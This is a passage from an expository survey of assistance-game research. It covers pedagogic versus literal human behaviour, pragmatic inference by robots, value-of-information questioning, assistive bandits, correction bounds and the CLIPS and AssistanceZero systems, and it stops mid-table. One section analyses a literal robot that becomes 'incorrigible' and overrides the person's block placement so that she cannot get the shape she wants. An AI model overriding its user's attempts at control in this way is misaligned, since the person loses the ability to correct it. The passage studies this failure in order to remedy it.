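In this example the cost depends only on which switch she presses. In the paperclip game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues it also depends on what she wants. Her message there is the two items she makes herself, and the earlier calculations left out what those are worth. At $\theta$ per paperclip and $1-\theta$ per staple, and with the robot making more of whatever she made, the totals are:

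| She makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | $2(1-\theta)$ | 90 staples | $90(1-\theta)$ | $92(1-\theta)$ |
| 1 of each | $1$ | 50 of each | $50$ | $51$ |
| 2 paperclips | $2\theta$ | 90 paperclips | $90\theta$ | $92\theta$ |

She should pick the row with the highest total. Staples and the mixture tie when $92(1-\theta) = 51$, which gives $\theta = 41/92$, or about 0.446. Paperclips and the mixture tie when $92\theta = 51$, at $\theta = 51/92$, or about 0.554. Between those two values she makes one of each.

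Somebody working alone would almost never make one of each, because that is worth 1 whatever $\theta$ is, and two of the better item are worth more unless $\theta$ is exactly 1/2. At $\theta = 0.49$, one of each is worth 0.02 less than two staples. But it leads the robot to make a mixture worth 50, while two staples would have led it to make 90 staples worth 45.9.

With a uniform prior, the average totals are:

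| What the two players do | Average reward |
|---|---|
| The robot ignores her and makes 50 of each | 51.5 |
| She acts as if alone, and the robot learns from it | 69.0 |
| She uses the thresholds 41/92 and 51/92 | 69.27 |
| The robot knows $\theta$ | 69.28 |

Nearly all the value comes from the robot responding to what she does. Teaching adds only 0.27 because it matters only for the 11% of preferences in the middle, but this is almost all of the remaining possible gain. The last 0.006 cannot be gained because her own items also count. When $\theta$ is between 4/9 and 41/92, the robot should ideally make the mixture, but the gain from this is smaller than the value she would lose on her own items by asking for it.

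This works without any change to the robot. If the robot expects her to act as if alone, it will interpret her making one of each as a sign that $\theta$ is exactly 1/2, and it will make 50 of each, as the better code requires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the game to prove that a person's best response to a robot that expects expert behavior may be to stop behaving like an expert. They conclude that designers should expect experienced users to do this.

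### Demonstrations that teach

They then tested this in simulation on a larger problem. A person steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the time, then the robot starts from a random square and acts alone for the second half. A square's value depends on how close it is to each of several landmarks. Both players know where the landmarks are, but only the person knows how much she likes or dislikes each one. The robot uses a standard method of inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward from behaviour), which assumes that she is only trying to collect reward.

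An expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, which teaches the robot where the best spot is and little else. The instructive demonstration is instead the path $\tau$ that maximises

$$\phi(\tau)^\top\theta \;-\; \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\rVert^2.$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ records how much of the path lies near each landmark, so the first term is the reward she collects on the way. The vector $\phi_\theta$ is the record the robot would expect, on average, from somebody with her preferences, and the second term penalises any mismatch between the two. The number $\eta$ sets how much reward she will give up to be understood. In one example, this path visited both of the good areas on the map, and the robot's estimate of her preferences was much closer to the truth.

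The instructive demonstrations beat the expert ones on all three measures, including how much reward the robot lost afterwards, across 500 random preferences with both 3 and 10 landmarks. But the simulated teacher had an advantage over most people, because she knew exactly which algorithm the robot was running and the experimenters had tuned $\eta$ for her in advance.

A follow-up varied how competent the robot expected her to be, and the robot did best with an intermediate setting. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from her path. Many different preferences would lead to the same perfect path, so she can't show a robot that expects perfection which of them she holds.

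### Literal, pedagogic and pragmatic

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates literal and pedagogic behaviour with a robot that has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. Walking on the pavement is always allowed. If the grass is forbidden, the person demonstrates a route along the pavement. If the grass is allowed, a literal human, who only wants to reach the destination, is equally likely to take either route. A pedagogic human deliberately crosses the grass to show the robot that it is allowed.

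The assistant starts with even odds that the grass is allowed, then sees her keep to the pavement. A literal assistant, which assumes a literal human, concludes that the grass is allowed with probability 1/3. A pragmatic assistant (which Milli and Dragan also call pedagogic) assumes a pedagogic human and concludes that the grass is certainly forbidden. The literal assistant infers too little if she is teaching, and the pragmatic one infers too much if she just happened to take the pavement.

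Russell points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that conventions for communicating preferences can emerge once a person responds to how the robot will interpret her behavior and the robot takes that into account.

### When each player allows for the other

It is not obvious where this mutual adjustment stops. She chooses her action in view of how the robot will read it, and its reading depends on how she chooses. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, look for a pair of policies that are consistent with each other. Let $Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; \theta)$ be the total reward the two can expect if the world is in state $s$, the robot holds beliefs $b$ about her preference, and they take actions $a_H$ and $a_R$. She sees the robot's action before she commits to her own, and chooses with probability

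$$\pi_H(a_H \mid s, b, a_R; \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; \theta)\big).$$

This is the same noisy choice rule as before, with $\beta$ again measuring her reliability, but $Q$ now includes the effects of whatever the robot will do later because of what it learns from her action. The robot updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule using this same $\pi_H$, and takes the action with the highest expected $Q$. So $Q$ depends on the update, the update depends on $\pi_H$, and $\pi_H$ depends on $Q$. Fisac and colleagues solve for all three together at each step, working backwards from the end of the task. She teaches the robot only as a means of getting more of what she wants.

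The test is a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. In one run, the person wants soup, but the robot starts by believing she wants salad. On her second turn she waits. A person who wanted salad, and who knew the robot was unsure, would have used that turn to add spinach, so the pragmatic robot works out that she wants soup. A literal robot sees the same actions but never works this out, because it assumes she acts as if the robot already knew the recipe.

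With four possible recipes, the two players cooked the right one with these probabilities:

| The person's reliability | Literal human and robot | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 24% | 29% |
| $\beta = 2.5$ | 38% | 70% |
| $\beta = 5$ | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

A fairly reliable teacher with a pragmatic robot did better than a flawless person with a robot that interpreted them literally. But the simulated teacher followed exactly the model that the robot assumed, and the comparison changes both the person and the robot. A designer therefore can't use these figures to predict how well a pragmatic robot would do with someone who isn't teaching.

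Consistency also doesn't determine what an action means, just as it didn't determine which lunch switch stands for rice. Fisac and colleagues expect people with a red and a blue button to press blue for a blue object, but the equations give no reason to prefer this to the reverse.

Finding such policies takes a lot of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced the game to the problem of a single coordinator, who at each step chooses an action for the robot and a complete rule for the person, with one action for each preference she might have. With 10 preferences and five actions, there are almost 10 million such rules. Malik and colleagues avoided listing them all by modifying the Bellman update, which computes the value of a situation from the immediate reward and the values of the situations that can follow. The person knows everything the robot knows as well as her own preference,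 so once the robot's plan is fixed, the modified update can find her best action for each preference separately. That takes 50 checks instead of almost 10 million, and the answer is still optimal. When Malik and colleagues solved larger games this way, the person used her actions to teach the robot, the robot interpreted them as teaching, and she ended up with more reward.

### A ceiling on what a literal assistant can believe

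Malik and colleagues' method still has to plan over everything the robot might come to believe, which is too slow for a robot that must respond immediately. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) look for games that a robot can solve quickly and exactly. They also find that interpreting messages literally can cause a worse failure than slow learning.

In their example a person and a robot are building one of two shapes out of four blocks. Two blocks already stand one on top of the other. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block, and then the robot places the last one. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong one scores −1:

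| Person, then robot | She wants wide | She wants tall |
|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | 2 |
| Top, side | 0 | 2 |
| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

Let $b$ be the robot's prior probability that she wants the wide shape. A literal robot asks what she would do if she were building alone. For the wide shape she would have to put her block at the side. For the tall one she could start either way, so she would choose the side half the time. If she does put her block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

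$$P(\text{wide} \mid \text{side}) = \frac{b}{b + \tfrac12(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

This is the highest probability the robot can assign, and it rests on the assumption that she makes no mistakes. The robot will add a second block at the side only if the probability is above 1/2, which requires $b > 1/3$.

Suppose $b$ is 0.2 and she wants the wide shape. If she puts her block at the side, the robot's belief rises to 1/3, so it puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If she puts hers on top, the robot is sure she wants the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side. Either way, she can't get the wide shape. Lazarski and Fisac call such a robot incorrigible, meaning the person cannot correct it, at least within this one turn.

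The same thing happens whenever a person's best actions for one goal are also among her best for another. If she has $k$ equally good solo actions for the goal she wants and $m$ for the rival goal, and she takes one that is best for both, the limit is $mb/(mb + k(1-b))$. If exactly the same actions are best for both goals, the robot learns nothing from them.

Russell argues that a robot uncertain about what people want will generally defer to their attempts to control it. The robot in the block example is uncertain and is trying to serve her, yet it overrides her because it can't tell which of her actions are attempts at control.

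### Four steps of reasoning

The remedy that Lazarski and Fisac propose starts from the literal reading and takes a few steps beyond it. The robot imagines, in turn:

1. H0, a person who acts as if she were alone.
2. R1, a literal robot that takes every person for H0 and usually, but not always, gives the response that looks best to it.
3. H2, a person who expects to deal with R1 and picks the action that gets the most out of it.
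4. R3, a robot that takes every person for H2. This is the policy that the real robot follows.

With $b = 0.2$, a moderately unreliable R1 responds to a block at the side with another at the side 34% of the time, and it mistakenly follows a block on top with another on top 12% of the time. For the wide shape, H2 expects 0.68 from the side and −0.24 from the top, so she chooses the side. For the tall shape, she expects 1.32 from the side and 1.76 from the top, so she chooses the top. The two actions would be equally good for somebody building the tall shape alone, but the top is better here because it leaves R1 in less doubt. R3 can therefore take a block at the side to mean "wide", and its belief approaches certainty the more reliable it assumes H2 to be.

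R1's unreliability is essential here. If R1 always gave its best response, H2 would get the tall shape whatever she did, and would have no reason to prefer either action. Even with R1's noise, she can have very little reason to prefer one. At $b = 0.01$, the top beats the side by only 0.017 for the tall shape, and R3's belief in "wide" passes 1/2 only if R3 assumes a person with $\beta$ of about 270. Such a person would almost never choose the worse of two options, even if they differed by only a fiftieth of a point. Lazarski and Fisac show that the reliability required of the person grows exponentially as R1 becomes more reliable.

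Real users wouldn't have to be that precise, because they deal with R3, not R1. In this example, R3 simply puts its block at the side whatever she does. Her own block then decides the shape, and the wrong choice loses her 2 points. So R3 corrects the fault more by leaving the decision to her than by inferring what she wants.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that these four steps produce a best possible code if the game meets two conditions. First, every goal must have a best action for H2, and no action may be best for two goals. Second, whichever of those actions she takes, the two must still be able to earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start. A computer can check both conditions and find the policies in time proportional to the product of the number of goals and each player's number of actions.

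The conditions are demanding. The person needs at least as many actions as goals, which rules out the lunch example because it has six wishes and two switches, even though rice and pasta satisfy all six. The paperclip game doesn't meet the conditions either, because a person with $\theta = 0.49$ has to give up 0.02 to be understood. Lazarski and Fisac leave the case where one action is best for several goals to future work. They tested their result by calculating the robot's beliefs in the two-shape task over a range of priors and reliabilities. These calculations confirm the algebra but involve no real users.

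### When the person is not teaching

Milli and Dragan have a general argument for the literal assistant. Write $U(H, R)$ for the expected shared reward of a human policy and an assistant policy. In any game with a shared reward,

$$U(H_{\text{ped}}, R_{\text{prag}}) \ge U(H_{\text{ped}}, R_{\text{lit}}) \ge U(H_{\text{lit}}, R_{\text{lit}}) \ge U(H_{\text{lit}}, R_{\text{prag}}).$$

Each step follows from a definition. The pragmatic assistant is a best response to the pedagogic human, so no other assistant does better with her. The pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal assistant as the literal human does, because she adjusted her behavior to that assistant. The literal assistant is a best response to the literal human. The human doesn't have to be perfectly rational for these steps to hold, as long as teaching doesn't make the outcome worse.

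Misreading a teacher is therefore never worse than misreading a non-teacher, and a designer who wants the best worst case should build the literal assistant. But the ranking doesn't say how far apart the four values are. In the block task with $b = 0.2$ they are:

| | Pedagogic human | Literal human |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic assistant | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Literal assistant | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Compared with the literal assistant, the pragmatic assistant gains 0.4 if the user teaches and loses 0.4 if she doesn't, because it misreads half of the people who want the tall shape as asking for the wide one. It is the better choice if more than half of users teach. In general, the share of teachers has to exceed $(1-3b)/(1-b)$, which is 14% when $b$ is 0.3 and 98% when $b$ is 0.01. When $b$ is above 1/3, the literal assistant also puts its block at the side every time, so the two do equally well.

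To study how many people teach, Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues, in which 60 online participants walked through grids of coloured tiles to a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the participant 2 points per step, so the robot had eight possibilities to tell apart. Half the conditions invited participants to teach by telling them that another person would watch their route, use what they learned from it in a different grid, and share the resulting points with them. In the other conditions, participants scored only for their own steps. Those invited to teach tended to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

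As the theorem predicts, a pragmatic robot watching literal participants identified the tiles less often than a literal robot watching teachers. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one when both watched human teachers, though the difference was not statistically significant. The pragmatic robot did better with simulated teachers, so its weaker result with human teachers came from how real people differ from the model.

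Part of the explanation is that some people didn't teach when asked to. The pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of the participants in the teaching condition. In a simulation with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot would still have been ahead at 90%, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways nobody has identified.

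Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic robot a better model of human behaviour, a blend of literal and pedagogic that predicted the participants' routes far more accurately, but the robot did no better at identifying the tiles. They attribute this to the difference between predicting a person's actions from her preferences and inferring her preferences from her actions. A model can improve its predictions by capturing how fast people walk or how often they double back, and still be wrong about the few choices that depend on their preferences.

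They also give a small numerical proof with two preferences, three messages and nine observations. The model that predicts the messages four times as well assigns the true preferences a probability of 0.125, while the other assigns them 0.148. However, the example depends on a bad prior, which treats the two preferences as equally likely although six of the nine observations come from one of them. The worse model's error happens to compensate for this. With a prior of 1/3 and 2/3, the better model assigns the true preferences 0.148 and the worse model 0.128. The general point still holds when both models are imperfect, but a designer should check the prior before rejecting a more accurate model of the user.

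Lazarski and Fisac argue in a brief reply to the objection that, whether or not its model of the person is accurate, a pragmatic robot responds more to what she does. This gives her more control over the outcome, and the robot is less prone to overconfidence than a literal one. The block task supports the claim about control. If the robot is literal and $b$ is below 1/3, a person who wants the wide shape can't get it, however well she understands the robot. A person who wants the tall shape may fail the first time with the pragmatic robot, but she can get it by putting her block on top, and she will probably notice this soon.

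"Whether or not the model is accurate" is too strong, though. People who never adapt do worse with the pragmatic robot in the same task, by 0.4 on average at $b = 0.2$. Lazarski and Fisac have no data on how quickly people would adapt. Milli and Dragan's data can't be used to measure this either, because the learner acted only afterwards, in another grid, and participants had no robot reactions to get used to.

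Whether a literal or a pragmatic reading is better depends on the user and the kind of message. A literal reading is safer for demonstrations from strangers that are recorded once and interpreted later. The case for a pragmatic reading is stronger when one person works with the same assistant every day and sees how it responds, especially if a literal assistant would prevent her from achieving some of her goals. In the mushroom experiment of Sumers and colleagues, pragmatic reading helped a good deal with instructions, which people had chosen purely to inform the listener. A route through a grid is harder to interpret because part of it serves only to get the walker to the goal.

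### A person who is still finding out what she likes

Everything so far assumes that the person knows $\theta$. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. A multi-armed bandit is a set of options with unknown average rewards, like a row of slot machines, and a player learns about an option only by trying it. In the assistive version, the person suggests an option in each round and the robot decides which one to take. She then sees how good the chosen option was, but the robot never does, so it can learn only from her suggestions.

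If she already knew which option she preferred and only occasionally suggested the wrong one, the robot could choose whatever she had suggested most often, and it would make only a limited number of mistakes no matter how long this went on. This can fail if she is still learning what she likes. Suppose a new café is better than her usual one but has a bad day when she first tries it. She goes back to the old café, the robot counts her suggestions and books the old café too, and neither learns that the new one is better. Chan and colleagues prove that the loss can then continue at a constant rate forever. A robot that knows she is learning can avoid this by booking each option again from time to time, less and less often, provided that she most often suggests the one with the best record so far.

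A person who learns well on her own is not always the easiest to help. For example, someone who repeats an option after a good result and switches at random after a bad one does poorly alone in the long run, because she keeps leaving good options after a single bad result. But if every result is either good or bad, the robot can infer exactly what the last result was from her suggestion. It can then play as well as if it saw every reward itself, without having to follow what she suggests.

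Chan and colleagues trained neural networks to assist several kinds of simulated learner over 50 rounds with four options. The table shows how much the assistance changed the total reward:

| How the person learns | The robot has the right model of her | The robot assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats after a good result, switches after a bad one | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Favours promising options she has tried less (upper credible limit) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
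| Takes the best so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Picks options in proportion to their chance of being best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Plays a nearly optimal strategy (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The learner in the top row lost 3.5 compared with always taking the best option, slightly more than the 3.2 lost by the best unassisted learner. The small loss in the bottom row comes from imperfect training, since the robot could have followed her suggestions. Thompson sampling works fairly well for a learner alone, but its random choices make the suggestions less informative, so the robot could add little. Across the strategies tested, the more a learner's first five suggestions revealed about which option was best, the less the assisted pair lost, with a correlation of −0.82.

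There is a matching lower bound. For the robot to choose wrongly among $N$ options with probability at most $f$, the person's suggestions must carry at least $(1-f)\log_2 N - 1$ bits about which option is best. With 16 options and an error rate of 10%, this is 2.6 bits. The two must also try enough options for her to learn which is best, since she can't convey what she doesn't know.

Wrong assumptions about how the person learns did a lot of damage. When the robot assumed that she already knew what she wanted, its help left her worse off than no help in four cases out of five. A robot trained for one kind of learner also often harmed another kind. All these learners were simple programs, and Chan and colleagues say that how real people learn still needs to be studied.

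The learner who switches after every bad result is easy to help partly because the robot can overrule her suggestions, so a bad suggestion does no harm. Chan and colleagues also tried a version in which the two take turns and her choices always go through. In this version, whenever she switches away from a good option, she spends a round on a worse one. They found her strategy less attractive under these rules, although learners who revealed more were still easier to help.

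## Using several messages: when to ask, act or wait

In most of the examples so far, the person sends one message and the assistant acts on it. If there is more time, the assistant can ask for another message, start on something useful, or wait and watch what the person does next. Each choice affects what the assistant will know later, so it has to plan ahead.

### The assistant's belief as a state

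A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is the standard model of planning when part of the situation is hidden. At each step, the planner chooses an action with only clues about the current state. The chances of each next state depend only on the current state and the action. An assistance game becomes a POMDP once the designer fixes the human policy. The person is then part of the environment, and her preference $\theta$ is the hidden part of the state. Laidlaw and colleagues credit this result to Shah and colleagues.

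The assistant can't see $\theta$, but it knows its own belief $b$, the probability it assigns to each preference after everything it has observed. If two histories lead to the same belief and the same visible situation, they call for the same action, so the belief can serve as the state. When the assistant asks a question $q$ and hears the answer $m$, Bayes' rule turns $b$ into a new belief $b_{q,m}$. In a game that ends when the assistant acts, the most it can expect is

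$$V(b) = \max\Big\{\max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,u(a;\theta),\ \ \max_q \Big[\sum_m P(m \mid q, b)\,V(b_{q,m}) - c(q)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The first term is the value of acting now. The second is the value of getting an answer and then facing the same choice again with the new belief, minus $c(q)$.

A computer can solve this equation backwards from the last possible question, but the work grows quickly. There are 31 yes/no questions about the six lunch wishes. If the second question may depend on the first answer, there are nearly 30,000 plans for asking two.

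### What a question is worth

The value of a single question is the expected improvement in the assistant's action:

$$\text{VoI}(q, b) = \sum_m P(m \mid q, b)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a;\theta) \mid m] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a;\theta)].$$

It is never negative if the assistant interprets answers correctly, because the assistant could always ignore the answer.

Suppose the kitchen has no switches but can phone the person and ask one yes/no question. "Is your wish 1, 2 or 3?" gives the kitchen the same information as the rice-and-pasta code, so it is worth asking if the penalty for asking is less than 1/3. The other 30 questions are all worth less. "Is your wish an odd number?" is worth nothing, like the odd-and-even rule for the switches. "Is it wish 6?" is worth 1/6. The kitchen serves pasta after a yes and soup after a no, and soup satisfies four of the five remaining wishes.

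The question about wish 6 provides only 0.65 bits on average, while the worthless question about odd numbers provides a full bit. For this reason, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) criticises choosing questions by information gain. It also criticises the common rule of asking until the assistant reaches a fixed level of confidence, because the right level depends on the stakes. Suppose an assistant is 95% sure which of two options a person wants, and asking loses 0.1. A question then saves, on average, 5% of the loss from a wrong choice. If booking the wrong restaurant loses 1, the question is worth 0.05 and the assistant should just book. If booking the wrong flight loses 10, the question is worth 0.5 and the assistant should ask.

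### When one question is not enough

An assistant that considers only one question at a time can miss the value of asking several. Suppose a person wants a cook to make one of four curries, which are mild lamb, hot lamb, mild vegetable and hot vegetable, all equally likely. The right curry is worth 1 to her and the others 0. The cook could also make an omelette, which is worth 0.6 to her whichever curry she wants. The cook can ask about the main ingredient and about the heat, but only in separate questions.

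After one answer, two curries remain. Guessing between them is worth 0.5, so the cook still makes the omelette, which is worth 0.6, and the first answer alone has added nothing. A second answer identifies the curry and raises the value to 1. If each question reduces the value by $c$, asking both gives $1 - 2c$, which is better than the omelette when $c$ is below 0.2. But a cook who looks only one question ahead compares $0.6 - c$ with 0.6 and never asks. At $c = 0.05$, this cook gets 0.6 instead of 0.9.

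The cook can avoid the mistake by working backwards. Once one question has been answered, the second is worth 0.4, and the cook can take this into account when deciding whether to ask the first. The highest penalty at which asking is worthwhile also differs between the first question and the second. With a penalty of 0.3 per question, the cook should not start asking, but if a waiter has already asked about the heat, the cook should ask about the ingredient.

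The failure is less severe if the cook can ask about a single curry. The answer to "Is it the hot lamb?" is yes a quarter of the time, so asking it raises the value to 0.7. A cook following the one-step rule then asks when $c$ is below 0.1, but still makes the omelette when $c$ is between 0.1 and 0.2. Asking about one curry at a time also takes 2.25 questions on average instead of 2.

The assistant that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built estimates the value of asking with a one-step rule, which assumes that it will act as soon as it has the answer. It would therefore never ask the cook's two questions. But it talks to people in ordinary language, so it could ask "Which curry would you like?" instead. An open question can replace several yes/no questions, so this limitation probably matters less for language models than for a device with two buttons.

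### Acting before asking

An assistant can also learn by acting and seeing whether the person objects. Suppose the kitchen serves soup without asking, and a person who doesn't want it says which dish to bring instead. If a mix-up reduces the value by $d$, the average value is $1 - d/3$, because soup is the wrong dish for one wish in three. Asking first always gives $1 - c$. Serving the soup is better if $d$ is less than $3c$, so a kitchen that can swap a dish in a minute should not phone first. If the dish can't be changed, the comparison is again between $1 - c$ for asking and $2/3$ for serving soup.

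When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues calculate whether an assistant should ask first, they include the user's chance to correct its answer, which earlier work on clarifying questions mostly left out. They tested this on ambiguous factual questions, with a simulated user who could accept or correct each answer. When corrections took little effort, the assistant often calculated that asking first was no better than answering and letting the user correct it.

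Some actions are useful whatever the person wants, so an assistant can take them before it knows more. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for someone who is out and can't yet say which filling she wants. Every pie needs a crust, so the robot makes the crust first and asks about the filling when she returns. If the crust takes 30 minutes and she is away that long, the pie is ready half an hour sooner than if the robot had to finish learning her preferences before it started to cook.

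Shah and colleagues contrast this with reward learning, where one process infers what the person wants and a separate one acts on the result. They see three benefits to having a single process do both. The assistant can make plans that depend on what it will learn later, as the baker does. It asks only about preferences that affect what it will do. It can also learn from what the person does around the house as well as from her answers to questions.

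Designers don't have to program these habits one by one, because the best solution to the game includes them. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) cites experiments by Woodward and colleagues in which neural networks trained on an assistance game learned to seek information and answer questions.

### How many corrections are enough

An assistant that never asks may still need only a limited number of corrections, however many tasks it does. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers an assistant that faces one task after another for the same person. Each task has a known reward, such as one for completing a parallel park. The person also has fixed preferences, such as courtesy to other drivers, which the assistant has to learn. These are represented by $d$ weights between −1 and 1. The assistant proposes a way of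 doing each task. If the proposal's total reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, the person says nothing. Otherwise the proposal counts as a mistake, and she shows the assistant what she would have done.

The assistant keeps an ellipsoid of weights that could be the user's and acts as if the weights at its centre were correct. A correction shows that her way of doing the task is better than the assistant's under her true weights, although it looked no better under the weights at the centre. Her weights must therefore lie on one side of a plane through the centre. The assistant discards the other half, finds the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining half, and then acts on the weights at the new centre.

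With ten weights, each correction shrinks the volume of the ellipsoid by at least 4.4%. The corrections can't go on forever, because they never remove weights that are within $\varepsilon/2$ of the truth. Amin and colleagues prove that the number of mistakes is at most

$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon},$$

however many tasks there are and in whatever order they come. For ten weights and a tolerance of 0.01, that is about 1,570 mistakes.

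A real user would give up long before that, but the bound is probably far from tight. The corresponding lower bound grows only as $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$. In its proof, each task requires the assistant to guess whether one weight is above or below the middle of its remaining range. Any assistant guesses wrong half the time, and the range halves after each guess. With ten weights and the same tolerance, this forces between 30 and 40 mistakes.

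If the assistant can choose the tasks, it needs far fewer demonstrations. It can set up a practice task in which the person's behaviour shows whether each weight is above or below a test value. Each demonstration then halves the range of possible values for every weight, so seven demonstrations are enough for an accuracy of 0.01, however many weights there are. But few real assistants could arrange such tasks.

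The bounds assume that the person notices every mistake and always demonstrates perfectly. Amin and colleagues say that an error she doesn't notice arguably shouldn't count as one. That may be reasonable for how a car is parked, but it is less convincing for an assistant that does her accounts, because she may not discover an error until a year later.

In a more realistic version, she demonstrates a single run of the task rather than a complete policy. She starts from the situation where the assistant went wrong, because a run from the beginning might never reach it. A single run also depends partly on chance, so the assistant collects a batch of corrections before it updates. This multiplies the bound by roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$.

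### How many demonstrations are enough

A person who wants to teach the assistant in advance can choose demonstrations that overlap as little as possible. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) describes a search for the smallest set of demonstrations that teaches a whole policy.

Suppose the teacher goes left instead of up in some square of a grid. This shows that going left is worth at least as much to her in the long run, which is a linear inequality on her reward weights. Her complete policy gives a list of such inequalities, many of which follow from others. The method removes the redundant ones and works out which inequalities each possible demonstration would reveal. It then chooses demonstrations greedily, as in the dish example, each time picking the one that reveals the most new inequalities.

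In the paper's first example, a grid of six squares has white squares and one grey one. In one demonstration the teacher reaches the goal without crossing the grey square, but she doesn't need a longer route to avoid it, so she may dislike both colours equally. If she starts from the top right corner instead, she has to take a longer route to avoid the grey square, and that single demonstration reveals as much as her whole policy would.

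An earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes picks the demonstrations that most reduce the volume of weights still possible, which it estimates from random points. Brown and Niekum compared the two on 20 random grids with eight features:

| Method | Steps demonstrated | Reward the learner lost | Squares with a wrong action | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 points | 5.2 | 1.54 | 31% | 9 minutes |
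| Volume, 10 million points | 8.5 | 0.56 | 19% | 2.9 hours |
| Covering the inequalities | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1 second |

The volume method stops too early. One reason is that when a teacher demonstrates two equally good actions in the same square, the two inequalities together form an equation. The weights that satisfy an equation have zero volume, so the method stops as if nothing were left to teach, even if many different weights are still possible.

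Brown and Niekum state a guarantee of $1 - 1/e$ for their method, which is the usual guarantee for covering as many inequalities as possible with a fixed number of demonstrations. However, their method adds demonstrations until it has covered all $n$ inequalities. Choosing demonstrations greedily may then take up to about $1 + \ln n$ times as many as necessary, or up to about four times as many for 20 inequalities.

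They also use the method as a benchmark for assistants that choose their own questions. Because only the teacher knows the weights, an assistant should usually need at least as many demonstrations as the teacher. On 100 random grids, an assistant that asked about the square where it was least sure what she would do did no better than one that asked at random. An assistant that asked where its error might do the most harm came close to the benchmark.

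### Combining instructions with observed actions

A person busy with a task sends the assistant messages through both her words and her actions. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, a system that uses both. For example, if someone puts three plates on a table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?", the assistant can infer from the number of plates that she wants three of each.

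CLIPS assumes that the person has a joint plan for herself and the assistant, and that she mentions only a few important steps of it. For each possible goal, the system works out a plan and estimates how likely the person would be to act as she did under that plan. A language model then estimates how likely she would be to say what she said. The system combines the two estimates using Bayes' rule to infer how likely each goal is, and the assistant takes the action with the lowest expected cost.

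The system must not treat its own past actions as evidence about the person's plan. If it has been standing still and interprets its inaction as part of their joint plan, it will conclude that she wants something she can get without its help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in which the person wants one of four gems, often behind locked doors, and on 25 household tasks. The table shows the average probability that each method gave to the true goal:

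| Method | Gem puzzles | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V, a 2023 model, given a picture and the rules | 0.29 | not tested |
| Human participants | 0.67 | not tested |

No method could reach 1, because some puzzles don't contain enough information to identify the goal. CLIPS's judgments correlated with those of 100 human participants at 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for how to help. In one puzzle, the person asks for a red door to be opened, but there are two. CLIPS opens the one that leads to both gems she might want.

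CLIPS handles uncertainty well in that puzzle, but it can't choose actions in order to reduce it. To keep planning manageable, it scores each action as if the goal will be known from then on. Under this approximation, called QMDP, asking a question never looks worthwhile, because the scoring already treats the uncertainty as about to disappear. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave planning over beliefs, including asking questions, to future work. Their method also lists every possible goal, which is feasible for four gems but not for much larger problems.

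### Learning to help in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game has more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, too many for any such list. The assistant can't ask questions, but it can wait. It gains 1 point for a correct block and loses 1 for a wrong one, so, leaving aside what it might learn from the person's reaction, it should place a block only if it is more than 50% sure that the block belongs there. It can dig the foundations early, when it knows little about the house, and leave the decorations until it has seen more.

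Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular reinforcement learning method that learns from trial and error without planning ahead. The assistant built none of the house, and after several improvements it still built only 7%. They think the reward was too noisy, partly because it also depended on what the person did. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any.

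Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AssistanceZero's network also predicts which type of block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and the search uses these predictions to simulate the next steps. The trained assistant built 27% of the house, and it did equally well when the researchers switched off the search after training.

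The assistant trained with a simulated person, so the simulation had to resemble real builders. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared several models with them. This is how much of a house each completed alone:

| Builder | After 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
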